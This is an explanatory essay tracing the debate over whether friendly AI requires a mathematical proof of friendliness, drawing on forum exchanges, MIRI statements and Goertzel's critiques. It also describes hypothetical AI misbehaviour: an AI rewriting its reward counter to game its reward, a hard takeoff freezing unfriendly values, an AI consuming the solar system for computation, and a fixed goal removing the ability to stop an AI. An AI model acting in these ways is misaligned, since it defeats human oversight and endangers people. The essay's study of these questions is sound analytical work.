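# Is provable friendliness a fair standard for judging alternatives to friendly AI?

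## What is friendly AI, and how did the argument about proof begin?

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence that is more capable than humans and whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. The term also refers to the research project of designing such a system. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. He developed the idea at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also describe the idea in their leading textbook on AI.

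An AI is friendly if it is good for humanity, whether or not anyone can show this in advance. Provable friendliness is a much stronger condition, because it requires a mathematical proof that the AI will be friendly, derived from a formal description of the system, its world and its goal. Critics have accused advocates of friendly AI of demanding such a proof and dismissing every other route to a good future for lack of one. The advocates reply that this is a straw man version of their position.

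### The exchange of March 2010

A short version of the argument took place in March 2010 on an online forum where people from the Singularity Institute debated sympathisers and sceptics. A contributor had posted a short essay in favour of whole brain emulation, running a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain. The contributor shared most of the Institute's worries. A self-improving AI could harm people out of malice or indifference, and the first superintelligence would have an advantage over later ones. But the contributor thought a friendly AI might be so much harder to build than an indifferent one that nobody would finish it in time. The essay proposed a shortcut, which was to start from minds that already exist and are mostly sane, and speed them up.

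In the discussion below the essay, the author wrote that humans can guide their own moral progress. The author conceded that the result would not be provably friendly, but said the question was how likely it was to be friendly. A critic who supported friendly AI research replied that "provable friendliness" was a straw man that had come up before. According to the critic, the research was meant to understand what is going on in any detail, and never to meet some extravagant standard. Without that understanding, the critic argued, value drift (change in what an agent or civilisation ultimately wants) would slowly carry the future away from anything its makers cared about.

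The author could not see how the remark was a straw man, since it described a deficiency in the author's own proposal and attributed nothing to the other side. They were supposed to be discussing which research did more to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. To answer that, they needed to know how likely a good outcome was on each path, and have some idea of how effort would change that likelihood.

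The critic replied that someone who reaches the right conclusion through a bad argument still needs correcting, whichever side the argument favours. The critic conceded that "straw man" was probably the wrong term, and now argued that the real error was to distinguish friendliness from provable friendliness at all. Once the author saw that this distinction was illusory, the critic said, the admitted weakness of brain emulation would turn out to be fatal. The critic added that nobody could estimate likelihoods without a solid understanding of what counts as success.

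The critic's first reply denied that friendly AI research sets an extravagant standard, but the second treated being friendly and being provably friendly as the same thing, which seems to bring that standard back. In doing so, the critic also dropped the accusation of a straw man. The two replies are consistent if the critic meant by "provable" only that an AI stays friendly for reasons its makers understand. The critic may have meant that friendliness without such reasons is an accident and will not last. The argument would then depend on the claim that it will not last, and the author disagreed with this, arguing that human preferences have changed for centuries and that they knew of no one who thought that was bad.

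### What the word "friendly" covers

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including AIs far more advanced than that. The term described an AI's behavior and not any particular mechanism, least of all a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky briefly summarized the content of friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he meant as a hint to fellow humans and not as something one could type into a machine.

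Friendly behaviour in this sense depends on the facts. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side is actually safer, even if its programmers did not know beforehand which side that was. A list of permitted acts is therefore not enough. He also discussed a story that sceptics liked to tell, in which somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The story is effective because everyone who hears it knows that this is unfriendly. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could come to understand fully the knowledge people use to make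 that judgement.

In one passage of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined perfect software, before considering any trade-offs. Such software is perfectly reliable, and its designers definitely know that it is, for reasons they can easily explain to non-programmers. It also needs only twenty lines of code and has a telepathic user interface. A perfect friendly AI creates zero risk. Yudkowsky then moved on from this ideal to design, so it would be unfair to quote the passage as a demand for certainty. It does show, however, that reliability known in advance was part of the ideal from the beginning.

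Later writers used the term in several ways. A forum contributor collected some of them in *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”* ("tabooing" a word means replacing it with what one means by it). The Singularity Institute's web page defined a friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote of "AI systems designed to be of low risk". For Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, a friendly AI was one with a stable, desirable utility function, a fixed rule for scoring outcomes whose score the AI tries to maximise. The contributor wondered whether some people privately meant a "provably friendly" AI, or one whose motivations express an ideal extrapolation of human values.

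An AI working from a slightly flawed extrapolation of human values could still do more good than harm, which would make it friendly by the Institute's definition but unfriendly by the strictest one. The contributor worried that people would slide between the broad and narrow meanings instead of arguing for the narrow approach. The 2010 exchange shows how easily that could happen. Nobody objects to an AI that is good for humanity, but the narrow definition also requires a particular architecture with a stable utility function. A copied human brain has no such function in any obvious form, so it would fail that definition regardless of how it was likely to behave.

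Muehlhauser answered that the broad meaning may hide its own difficulty. If a superintelligent AI could benefit humanity only by combining and extrapolating human values, and nobody ever managed to make sense of that operation, then friendly AI would be incoherent even though the phrase "beneficial to humanity" sounds clear. Others in the same discussion compared the case with quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. One participant argued that anyone who knows exactly what "quicksort" means already knows how to do it, and that anyone who knew in enough detail what "friendly AI" meant would likewise already have its source code. Another objected that knowing what one wants from an algorithm is different from having the algorithm. People can describe precisely what a general solution to the halting problem would do (tell, for any program, whether it ever stops), but no such solution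 exists. The objection seems right, and it matters because a proof of friendliness needs both an exact statement of what is wanted and a system that delivers it.

### Self-modification and hard takeoff

The advocates of friendly AI doubted that a superhuman AI could be built the way most engineers work, by building, testing and repairing without proofs, mainly because the AI may rewrite its own code or build a successor. Yudkowsky expected that self-improvement, added hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons could take an AI enormously past the human level, and very quickly on a human timescale. He therefore set strict design rules. A solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such tricks may work for a while but will fail in the long run. Designers should also assume, to be cautious, that nobody can hold the AI back by force.

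A hard takeoff, or "FOOM" in the slang of the time, is a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability that happens too fast for people to intervene. *What I Think, If Not Why* gives a rough calculation of the speed in serial operations, the steps a processor must carry out one after another. At two gigahertz, a processor carries out about 10^15 of them in a week and about 10^19 in a century, which is a narrow range on the scale of such quantities. So if a takeoff happens at all, it will probably look fast to a human. The argument does not need a one-week takeoff, and by the same account two years (about 10^17 operations) would be fast enough.

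The essay then describes two ways such a takeoff could go. In the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Each change is a net improvement, but some may shift the AI's values. Once the AI is clever enough to improve itself in a guaranteed way, its values freeze permanently, whatever they are by then. In the desired case, the researchers work from deep insight, and the AI is friendly.

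If this picture is correct, people must get any assurance before the takeoff, since they will have no chance to repair a mistake afterwards. That is the main reason discussion of proof focused on friendly AI rather than on other software. If AI instead improves over decades in plain view, ordinary testing keeps much of its value. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated the matter at length, with the economist Robin Hanson as Yudkowsky's main opponent, and they discussed fast takeoffs by brain emulations as well as by AIs. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build such systems, called the Institute's whole argument the "Scary Idea" and rejected its premises. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) gave the absence of a "provably Friendly architecture" as the argument's first step.

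In an October 2013 conversation published by MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, and that he did not particularly expect this to change. The Institute's mission was therefore to "just go do it".

### The alternatives

Three other routes to a good outcome recur in the dispute. One is whole brain emulation, the route discussed in the 2010 essay. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap issued by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was the standard technical report on the subject. The approach is attractive because an emulation, or upload, would begin with human motives, whereas an AI's designers would have to specify motives from nothing. In the 2010 discussion, some people at the Singularity Institute said they would rather see uploads arrive first than an AI whose makers did not know what they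 were doing. They doubted that hastening uploads was the best use of additional money, which is a more modest objection than the absence of a proof.

Heuristic AI is built with methods that work in practice but have no theory proving how they behave. Its developers learn by experiment and correct as they go. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) defended this approach in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, though they thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee friendliness in advanced AI. They denied that the lack of a guarantee leaves only a choice between throttling AI development and plunging recklessly into the unknown. They looked for ways to make new systems "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly.

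People would use limited AI as a tool or keep it within narrow bounds. An Oracle AI only answers questions. A Nanny AI, one of Goertzel's proposals, would watch over humanity and hold off dangerous technologies without remaking the world. Muehlhauser and Salamon suspected that such limits save less work than they appear to, because building a Nanny AI may require solving all the problems of full friendly AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned similarly that anyone who could design a utility function that makes an Oracle safe could most likely design a friendly AI too, and would not need the restriction. When Muehlhauser defended the claim about Nanny AI, the contributor who had collected the definitions fairly objected that a Nanny AI is not necessarily a friendly AI just because anyone able to build the first could also build the second.

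None of these routes offers a proof of friendliness. Friendly AI research did not offer one in 2010 either, when it was a plan to look for the theory that a proof would need. A strict demand for proof would therefore have ruled out every proposed option, including the Institute's own. Anyone who applied it only to the alternatives would have been comparing their state at the time with what friendly AI researchers hoped to achieve eventually.

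### Three ways to make a straw man

People use "straw man" for several different faults. The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished two of them. A speaker may misstate an opponent's view, such as by turning "we should understand the system in detail before we run it" into "we demand a mathematical guarantee that nothing will go wrong". Or a speaker may report a view accurately but choose its weakest holder, such as a forum commenter who did insist on a theorem, and then treat refuting that person as refuting everyone on that side. This second fault is often called a weak man. A third, the hollow man, is an invented view that nobody holds, usually introduced with a phrase like "some people say".

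Each charge needs its own evidence. To show a misstatement, one has to set the paraphrase beside the original. To show a weak man, one has to point to a better advocate who argued differently. Naming one person who really held the view is enough to refute the charge of a hollow man. So "nobody serious ever demanded proof" and "you have misread what we demanded" are different defences, and a person who offers both needs a separate set of quotations for each.

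The 2010 essay did not plainly commit any of these faults, since it attributed no view to anyone. But people rarely concede that a plan is not provably friendly unless they believe someone is asking for proof, so the concession implied that opponents were, which understandably annoyed the critic. We can check whether that was accurate by reading what Yudkowsky and his colleagues asked for. The critic's later claim, that friendliness without proof is no friendliness at all, doesn't depend on whether any of them demanded a proof. The essay's own question was how likely each path was to end well. That has to be answered separately, and in 2010 it meant estimating how minds that nobody had yet built were likely to behave.

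## Did anyone demand a proof of friendliness?

A person who asks for a proof of friendliness may be making any of four claims. The certainty claim is that a proof would put a good outcome beyond doubt. The sufficiency claim is that a proof may leave some doubt but is enough to make running the AI reasonable. The necessity claim is that an AI that nobody has proved friendly will almost certainly turn out badly. The much more modest confidence claim is that proofs about an AI's internal workings give people more reason to trust it than they would otherwise have.

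Someone can think a proof is necessary without thinking it is sufficient. A plane needs fuel to cross the Atlantic, but it can still crash with full tanks. Much of the dispute over whether critics attacked a straw man comes from confusing these two claims. Critics usually attacked the claim that a proof would provide certainty. Advocates disowned that claim, but some still maintained that a proof was necessary.

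### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2005

In the mailing-list message *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) wanted the designers of a friendly AI (FAI) to have a model of the AI that put essentially all of its probability on friendly outcomes, given the starting data, the starting code, and chips that behaved as their designer said they did. He would also assign some probability to errors in the transistors and in the chip's specification, and require that a single flipped bit not destroy the system.

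He then defined friendliness in technical terms as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An invariant is a property that stays the same through every change, so friendliness would have to survive each time the AI's code was rewritten. This definition makes provability part of what friendliness means. The critic in the March 2010 exchange did much the same by rejecting the distinction between friendliness and provable friendliness.

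The same message shows that Yudkowsky did not think such a proof was enough. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that maximises the reward it receives. Suppose someone built a self-improving version and proved that it would always maximise its "reward channel". The AI might reinterpret the reward channel as an internal counter that it could easily increase, which would still match the formal definition. The theorem would hold, he wrote, "but you would have proved something unhelpful". Even if the AI never did this, it would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward high, with no regard for human lives.

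Yudkowsky divided the work into four problems: finding a class of invariants that a self-improving AI could provably keep, designing an AI that proved it kept a given invariant, reliably turning a human intention into an invariant, and intending something good. Only the first two are problems of proof in the ordinary sense. For the third, he hoped the AI itself could formally check the link between intention and invariant, but he accepted that the check might reach only 90% probability, so he was not demanding certainty at that step.

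Yudkowsky explained what he valued in proofs in another message that September, which MIRI later quoted in a footnote to *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). He wrote that no known algorithm could prove the design of a computer processor correct on its own within the age of the universe, but that a machine can check the whole proof if people choose the intermediate results. The conclusion would still not be certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent. If they are consistent, though, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, since the steps do not each add a separate chance of failure. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct in this way.

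Others on the list already thought talk of proof was misplaced. Richard Loosemore wrote that "Proofs are for mathematicians" and compared proving things about an AI's behaviour to proving that no tree could ever evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. He wanted to build small cognitive systems with various kinds of motivation, let them interact in simple virtual worlds and watch for signs of breakdown. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, answered that the comparison showed only that a verifiable AI would look more like software than like an organism. He called Loosemore's experiments "ridiculously unsafe" and thought that working out an AI's motives by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. Wilson did not say that a proof would settle the matter, but he came close to saying that proof is necessary, because he ruled out trial and error and had only formal verification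 to put in its place.

### The phrases of 2008

By 2008 Yudkowsky was writing in stronger terms. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published that September, he described looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed to build in 1997 and realising that it could have killed everyone. His careful arguments for pressing on without full knowledge would not have changed the result. He concluded that the only resolution that could have saved him was to go no further until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

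The essay mentions no theorem, although this sounds like a demand for certainty when read alone. Yudkowsky was mainly attacking people who treat their own ignorance as a reason to take the chance. He compared them to lottery players who ask how anyone can be so sure they won't win.

Yudkowsky's readers drew conclusions about proof anyway. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, understood the plan as finding an extremely robust solution to friendliness before building a powerful AI. He thought this was risky because people working on friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AI, so the careful team was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter took the plan further than Yudkowsky had and argued that any solution robust enough would have to be "proof-based programming".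 The commenter reasoned that if an overflow error (a number growing too large for the memory set aside for it) could raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10^-3 to 10^50, the programmers need a very strong assurance that no overflow will happen.

The words critics later quoted come from the following months. In an October post, Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase, and in a comment the same month he described a friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". In December he wrote that he hoped programmers with strong insight into intelligence would create a mind whose self-modifications are "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". He added that this was "the only way I can see" to aim precisely enough to make the AI friendly.

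That is a qualified claim that proof is necessary. "The only way I can see" leaves open that someone else might find another way. The proof is also narrower than a proof of friendliness, because it covers the AI's changes to itself and not its effects on the world. "Provably noncatastrophic" is a weaker requirement still, since it allows a rewrite to be a mistake as long as it is provably not a disastrous one.

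Yudkowsky made a similar correction in a forum discussion about a philosopher. The philosopher had reportedly told an AI conference that the only safe AI would be one built on a consistent logic, so that people could verify that certain undesirable statements were false in it. Yudkowsky thought the claim might be right or wildly wrong depending on what the philosopher meant, and said that "the only" would have to go. But he was "pretty doubtful" of any humans attempting recursive self-modification without a logical proof of correctness to start with.

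### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel named the necessity claim the "Scary Idea". As he stated it, progress towards advanced AGI (artificial general intelligence) without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something closely analogous, "is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He said that many people had worded the idea in different ways and that he had tried to capture it fairly. He found no clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from what people at the Singularity Institute seemed to believe.

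Goertzel reconstructed the argument as four claims. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds is unlikely to be friendly to humans. Second, human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon diverge from them. Third, a hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI passes a certain level of intelligence. Fourth, a hard takeoff that does not start from a "provably Friendly" design will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. For example, he thought human values were robust, since they have changed over time and already take several forms.

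Goertzel also complained that "it's rarely clarified what 'provably' really means". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so he suggested that a provably safe AI might be one whose safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He wondered whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute itself, and he doubted that such an AI was feasible in any case. Yudkowsky's 2005 messages do contain an answer, which includes working chips and consistent axioms among the assumptions, but the complaint was fair because someone who had read only the phrases of 2008 would not have known this.

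Goertzel wrote the essay because of comments on his blog. He had posted about OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and many readers influenced by the Institute had replied that creating an AGI without a proof of friendliness amounts to killing everyone. One told him that proceeding without being "100% sure that it's safe" was committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought this commenter was probably not directly affiliated with the Institute, but "a bunch" of others had commented too, and more wrote to him by email. Apart from that one quotation, we have only his summary of what they wrote, and he was the person they were attacking. His account is still good evidence that some people demanded certainty.

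When forum members discussed Goertzel's essay, one replied that he had mistaken Yudkowsky's aim. According to this member, Yudkowsky wanted to put off building an AI until people understood enough about morality and human values. The member compared this to debugging. A programmer can patch the line that seems to cause a fault, or can work to understand the program well enough to find the conceptual mistake behind it. The member said that Yudkowsky recommended the second approach and that Goertzel was calling it "proving correctness". Someone then quoted the December 2008 sentence about provable self-modifications. The member answered that it was consistent with this reading, because it meant the AI proving to itself that a change would preserve its values, not the designers proving that the AI was harmless.

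That distinction is real, and Goertzel blurred it. His phrase "provably non-dangerous AGI" describes the finished system and its effects, whereas Yudkowsky had written about rewrites. Otherwise, Goertzel's version is close to the original. Yudkowsky had said that the only way he could see to create a friendly AI involved proof, and he expected an unfriendly one to be fatal. Goertzel had also allowed for "something closely analogous" to a proof.

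Muehlhauser and Goertzel returned to the subject in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), when Muehlhauser was running the Institute. Goertzel clarified that the hostile comments had come from "SIAI zealots (not the principals, I hasten to note)". According to Goertzel, some had even written that the Institute had proved OpenCog would kill all humans if it reached human level, though the Institute had not proved this.

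Goertzel also recalled that Michael Anissimov, a long-time Institute staff member, had promised him a systematic argument that an AGI built without "a rigorous theory of Friendliness" would almost certainly kill everyone. Neither Anissimov nor anyone else at the Institute had produced it by March 2012. If Goertzel remembered the promise correctly, at least one staff member accepted a version of the Scary Idea that called for a rigorous theory instead of a proof. Muehlhauser did not disown the idea. He thought Goertzel's main complaint was that nobody had written up the Institute's positions formally, and said he shared it. Goertzel corrected him, saying his main complaint was that some of the positions seemed "almost certainly WRONG".

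### MIRI's denial and its slogan

In October 2013, MIRI denied that it was promising certainty. It wrote that an AI can never be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely sure that a formal specification captures everything people care about or that the reasoning contains no errors. It argued that formal methods are still worth using because, all else equal, they give more confidence than people could otherwise have.

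A few lines later, MIRI summed up by saying that something as complex as friendly AI "might work" if people prove it correct, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." This makes proof necessary but not sufficient, and it is a stronger claim of necessity than in 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote only of the one way he could see. A forum participant had earlier written that an AI nobody has proved friendly "has no chance at all of working". Another participant in that discussion thought people worried about certainty were missing the point, and that a 50% chance "would be awesome".

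MIRI qualified the slogan in a footnote, saying that it did not expect to verify an entire AGI or think anyone would need to. An early AGI might have several layers, with only the top layer of control built to allow proofs. Even so, the word "definitely" has little support. MIRI had argued that proofs are precise and complement testing. These are good reasons to want a proof, but they do not show that an AI without one is sure to fail.

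According to another footnote, MIRI staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often misunderstood them. People often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AGI, but the post's author could not find him using the phrase. If he had, he had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. In October 2014, after a reader sent in several passages, MIRI added the three from 2008 and the one from September 2005 to the footnote.

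MIRI was honest to print the contrary evidence under its own denial. The addendum says the passages "could have contributed to this confusion", which seems right for "provably correct Friendly AI". But that description doesn't fit the December 2008 sentence, which means much the same as MIRI's slogan, so readers who came away thinking that Yudkowsky considered proof necessary were not confused.

MIRI's technical work was much more limited than either side's slogans suggest. In 2013 it published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which reported research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals. The obvious way of formalising this runs into the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty related to Gödel's theorems. Roughly, an agent that reasons by proof has trouble trusting a successor that relies on the same proof system. The researchers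 showed technical ways around the obstacle but said that these only partly solved the underlying puzzles. A complete solution would have shown how an agent could keep its goals while building successors, but not whether those goals were good for humanity.

### The argument of 2014

In 2014 members of the same forum tried to state the best case against MIRI. One wrote that MIRI intended to build a provably friendly AI, which would require a formal definition that captured exactly what friendliness was supposed to mean, and then a proof. The member argued that people were unlikely to complete either step without error. Yet all of MIRI's public research, the member wrote, seemed to concern formal proof, with nothing on testing, confinement, fail-safe mechanisms or the analysis of failure probabilities.

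A member of MIRI's staff wished that people would stop repeating that MIRI was working on provably friendly AI, because "as far as I can tell, we've never claimed that". The staff member said people had heard "proof" and "Friendliness" in the same sentence and drawn that conclusion without reading the papers. MIRI used mathematical logic because it was a good language for toy models, which could give researchers some idea of the problems of controlling an AGI. Testing and failure analysis needed more knowledge of the eventual system than anyone had. The staff member also quoted Yudkowsky, who had written that the point of proof was to stop the risk of catastrophe from building up with each self-modification, not to achieve "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

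A critic was suspicious of this answer. MIRI had once justified its work on proof by saying that nobody could confine or test a self-improving AI, so "we need to get it provably right on the first try". Now that people had criticised this reason, the critic said, MIRI was citing toy models instead and claiming they had been the reason all along. The critic thought the new reason was better, but found it natural to doubt the judgement of people who change their reasons and still conclude that the course they had already chosen is best. Another participant asked whether this was a motte and bailey, in which someone retreats to a modest claim when attacked and returns to the ambitious one afterwards.

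The staff member asked where anybody from MIRI had said "provably right on the first try", and what the phrase would mean, since nobody can write a specification that includes the entire universe. The critic had supplied several quotations from Yudkowsky, including one about saving the human species with "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". In them Yudkowsky showed great ambition but didn't mention proof. According to the staff member, MIRI wanted "a sufficient guarantee of stably friendly behavior" before anyone passed a point of no return, but never expected to have a definite proof of it.

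Both sides overstated their case. The critic had attributed a sentence to MIRI and could not produce a source. The staff member's "we've never claimed that" was hard to reconcile with "provably correct Friendly AI", and MIRI had published a slogan about proof the year before. The supposed change of reasons is harder to judge, because the two reasons are compatible. Researchers can use logic for toy models today and also believe that an AI will eventually need proofs. But the staff member did not defend the slogan, which suggests at least a change of emphasis.

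The staff member had said that proofs of particular internal properties give more assurance than one would otherwise have. Someone else in the thread asked whether "otherwise" meant having no assurance at all or using informal methods. The claim is nearly trivial if the comparison is with no assurance, but substantial if it is with testing and experience. Another participant objected that a fixed, proved goal might take away the ability to tell an AI to stop.

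### Yudkowsky's later standard

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. He wrote before the list that he considered alignment (getting an AI to pursue the right goals) lethally difficult even without requiring "ideal or perfect goals of 'provable' alignment" or absolute certainty that an AI would spare everyone.

Yudkowsky then said he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with a less than fifty percent chance of "killing more than one billion people". By pivotal he meant large enough to stop other people from building a dangerous AI afterwards. This bar is far below the standards of any other kind of engineering. He set it that low to argue that nearly all the difficulty was in making everyone's death less than certain. He thought a team that could do this could probably bring the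 risk under 5% with only slightly more effort.

He also stopped requiring a particular method. "I don't care how you got there", he wrote, as long as people had "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI would not kill literally everyone. This is incompatible with the 2013 slogan, because an AI that nobody has proved correct can now pass if there are other good grounds for believing it won't kill everyone. Yudkowsky did not expect any existing technique to provide such grounds, so he judged the alternatives as harshly as before.

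The essay contains half of the sentence that the 2014 critic attributed to MIRI, but not the word "provably". Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because an unaligned AI at a dangerous level of intelligence leaves nobody to make a second attempt.

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin their answer to *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* with "No." They do not want humanity to wait for a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good. They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because whoever wrote it might be wrong about how the real world works, and probably not worth pursuing even if it were possible. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, a far greater danger than faulty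 seatbelts.

By then others were arguing for proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed building AGIs that provably satisfy requirements set by humans, and called this "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". Saying that only proof can guarantee safety is weaker than saying that an AI without proof is doomed. But Tegmark and Omohundro did offer a guarantee, unlike MIRI, which had insisted for ten years that it offered none.

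### Which version is the straw man?

The table sorts these statements by claim.

| Claim | Who asserted it | Who denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: a proof puts a good outcome beyond doubt | Tegmark and Omohundro come nearest, with a path that "guarantees" safety (2023) | Yudkowsky (2005), MIRI (2013), Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
| Sufficiency: a proof is enough to run the AI | Tegmark and Omohundro, for AGIs that provably meet human requirements (2023) | Yudkowsky (January 2005), MIRI (2013) |
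| Necessity: an AI without a proof will almost certainly turn out badly | Yudkowsky, as far as he could see (December 2008); commenters on Goertzel's blog (2010); MIRI (2013) | Goertzel (2010), Yudkowsky by implication (2022) |
| Confidence: proofs about internals give more reason for trust | MIRI (2013) and its staff (2014) | Loosemore, who thought proof out of place here (2005) |

The claim that Yudkowsky or MIRI believed a proof would make friendliness certain is a straw man, and was already one in 2005. Quoting the man who made the Holocaust comparison to refute the Institute is attacking a weak man, because he existed but did not speak for it. It is also wrong to say that they wanted a theorem about an AI's effects on humanity, although the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" is easy to read that way.

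In December 2008, Yudkowsky published the view that nothing would work without proof, with the qualification that he could see no other way. MIRI held the same view in October 2013, qualified only in a footnote. Saying that they believed this was therefore not a straw man, though anyone who attributes it to Yudkowsky after 2022 is out of date.

The essay on brain emulation was written in March 2010, between those two statements, and its author had good reason to expect an objection about proof. The critic who replied that the research was about understanding also had a point, since Yudkowsky's December 2008 passage mentions "strong insight into intelligence" before proof. But Yudkowsky was writing about hitting a narrow target with an AI designed from scratch, so his sentence does not rule out an emulation, which starts with human motives. To use the necessity claim against emulations, the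 critic also needed a reason to think that human motives would not last in a mind that people can copy, speed up and edit.

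## What would a proof of friendliness leave open?

Suppose a team proves that its AI is friendly, and a computer checks every line of the proof. The team has then shown that if the machine matches its formal description, and the world behaves like the team's model of it, the AI's actions will meet the team's specification of "friendly". The computer can check only that this conclusion follows from the description, the model and the specification. People have to judge by other means whether the description fits the real code and the chips that run it, whether the model fits the real world, and whether the specification fits what they want.

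An AI might run a city's water supply with a proof that it will never let the water become unsafe. The description fails if a faulty memory chip changes a stored number. The world model fails if it leaves out the lead in old pipes. The specification fails if it defines "unsafe" by a list of ninety banned chemicals and the AI adds a poison that isn't on the list. The derivation fails if its author overlooked the case of a nearly empty reservoir. Any one of these faults could let harmful water reach residents despite the proof.

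Yudkowsky wanted to prove only that the AI would try to maximise its goal function given its beliefs, and would keep doing so as it modified itself. Goertzel's *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), a blog post on AIs that keep their goals, quotes him as saying that this "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". Such a theorem needs no model of the outside world, but it doesn't guarantee any outcome there. An AI with false beliefs about which chemicals are poisonous could poison a city without violating the theorem. To show that the AI would succeed as well as try, its makers would still need to know something about the world and about how well the AI understands it.

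### How people broke "provably secure" systems

Cryptographers have decades of experience with systems they call provably secure. In 2013, MIRI cited failures of such systems to explain why it did not promise certainty.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system with a proof. The user picks two large secret primes, multiplies them and publishes the product, n. To encrypt a message, written as a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. To decrypt the message, the user finds a square root in this arithmetic, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone else with an efficient way of decrypting could use it to factor n, which means recovering the primes. Cryptographers assume that factoring is hard, but nobody has proved it, so the system's security still depends on an unproved assumption.

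Ron Rivest soon pointed out a different problem. An attacker may be able to trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, which cryptographers call a chosen-ciphertext attack. In a toy version with n = 77, the attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, divides by 77, and sends the remainder, 23, as though it were an ordinary encrypted message. Four numbers below 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67) give the remainder 23 when treated this way, and the user cannot tell which one the attacker started from. If the user sends back 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35 and finds the largest number that divides both 35 and 77, which is 7, one of the secret primes. Two of the four possible answers reveal a secret prime like this, and after either of the other two the attacker tries again.

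Rabin's proof was correct, and the attack uses it. He had shown that any method of decrypting can be used to find the primes, and here the attacker uses the user's decryptions as the method. The fault was in the specification, which left out attackers who could ask for decryptions. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher found a similar gap in an early version of RSA, another encryption system, and broke it by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks.

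Other attacks exploit what a proof's description of the system leaves out. A real computer uses power and gives off electromagnetic radiation, and an attacker who measures these can sometimes break the encryption by statistical analysis. Security proofs usually ignore such side channels because they describe a computer as something that turns inputs into outputs. Proofs about ordinary software can miss errors in much the same way. For nine years, a search routine in the standard Java libraries contained a bug that appeared only with very large lists, when the sum of two list positions exceeded the largest number the program could store in that variable. A proof that treated the positions as ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, would have missed it.

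Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007, Alexandra Boldyreva and her colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later, another group showed it was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

These cases are encouraging in one respect, since people found the faults by attacking the systems and could then replace those systems. Nobody could do that with a friendly AI after a hard takeoff. MIRI also expected "friendly" to be much harder to specify than "secure", because it involves a lot of philosophy, which MIRI thought humans were notoriously bad at.

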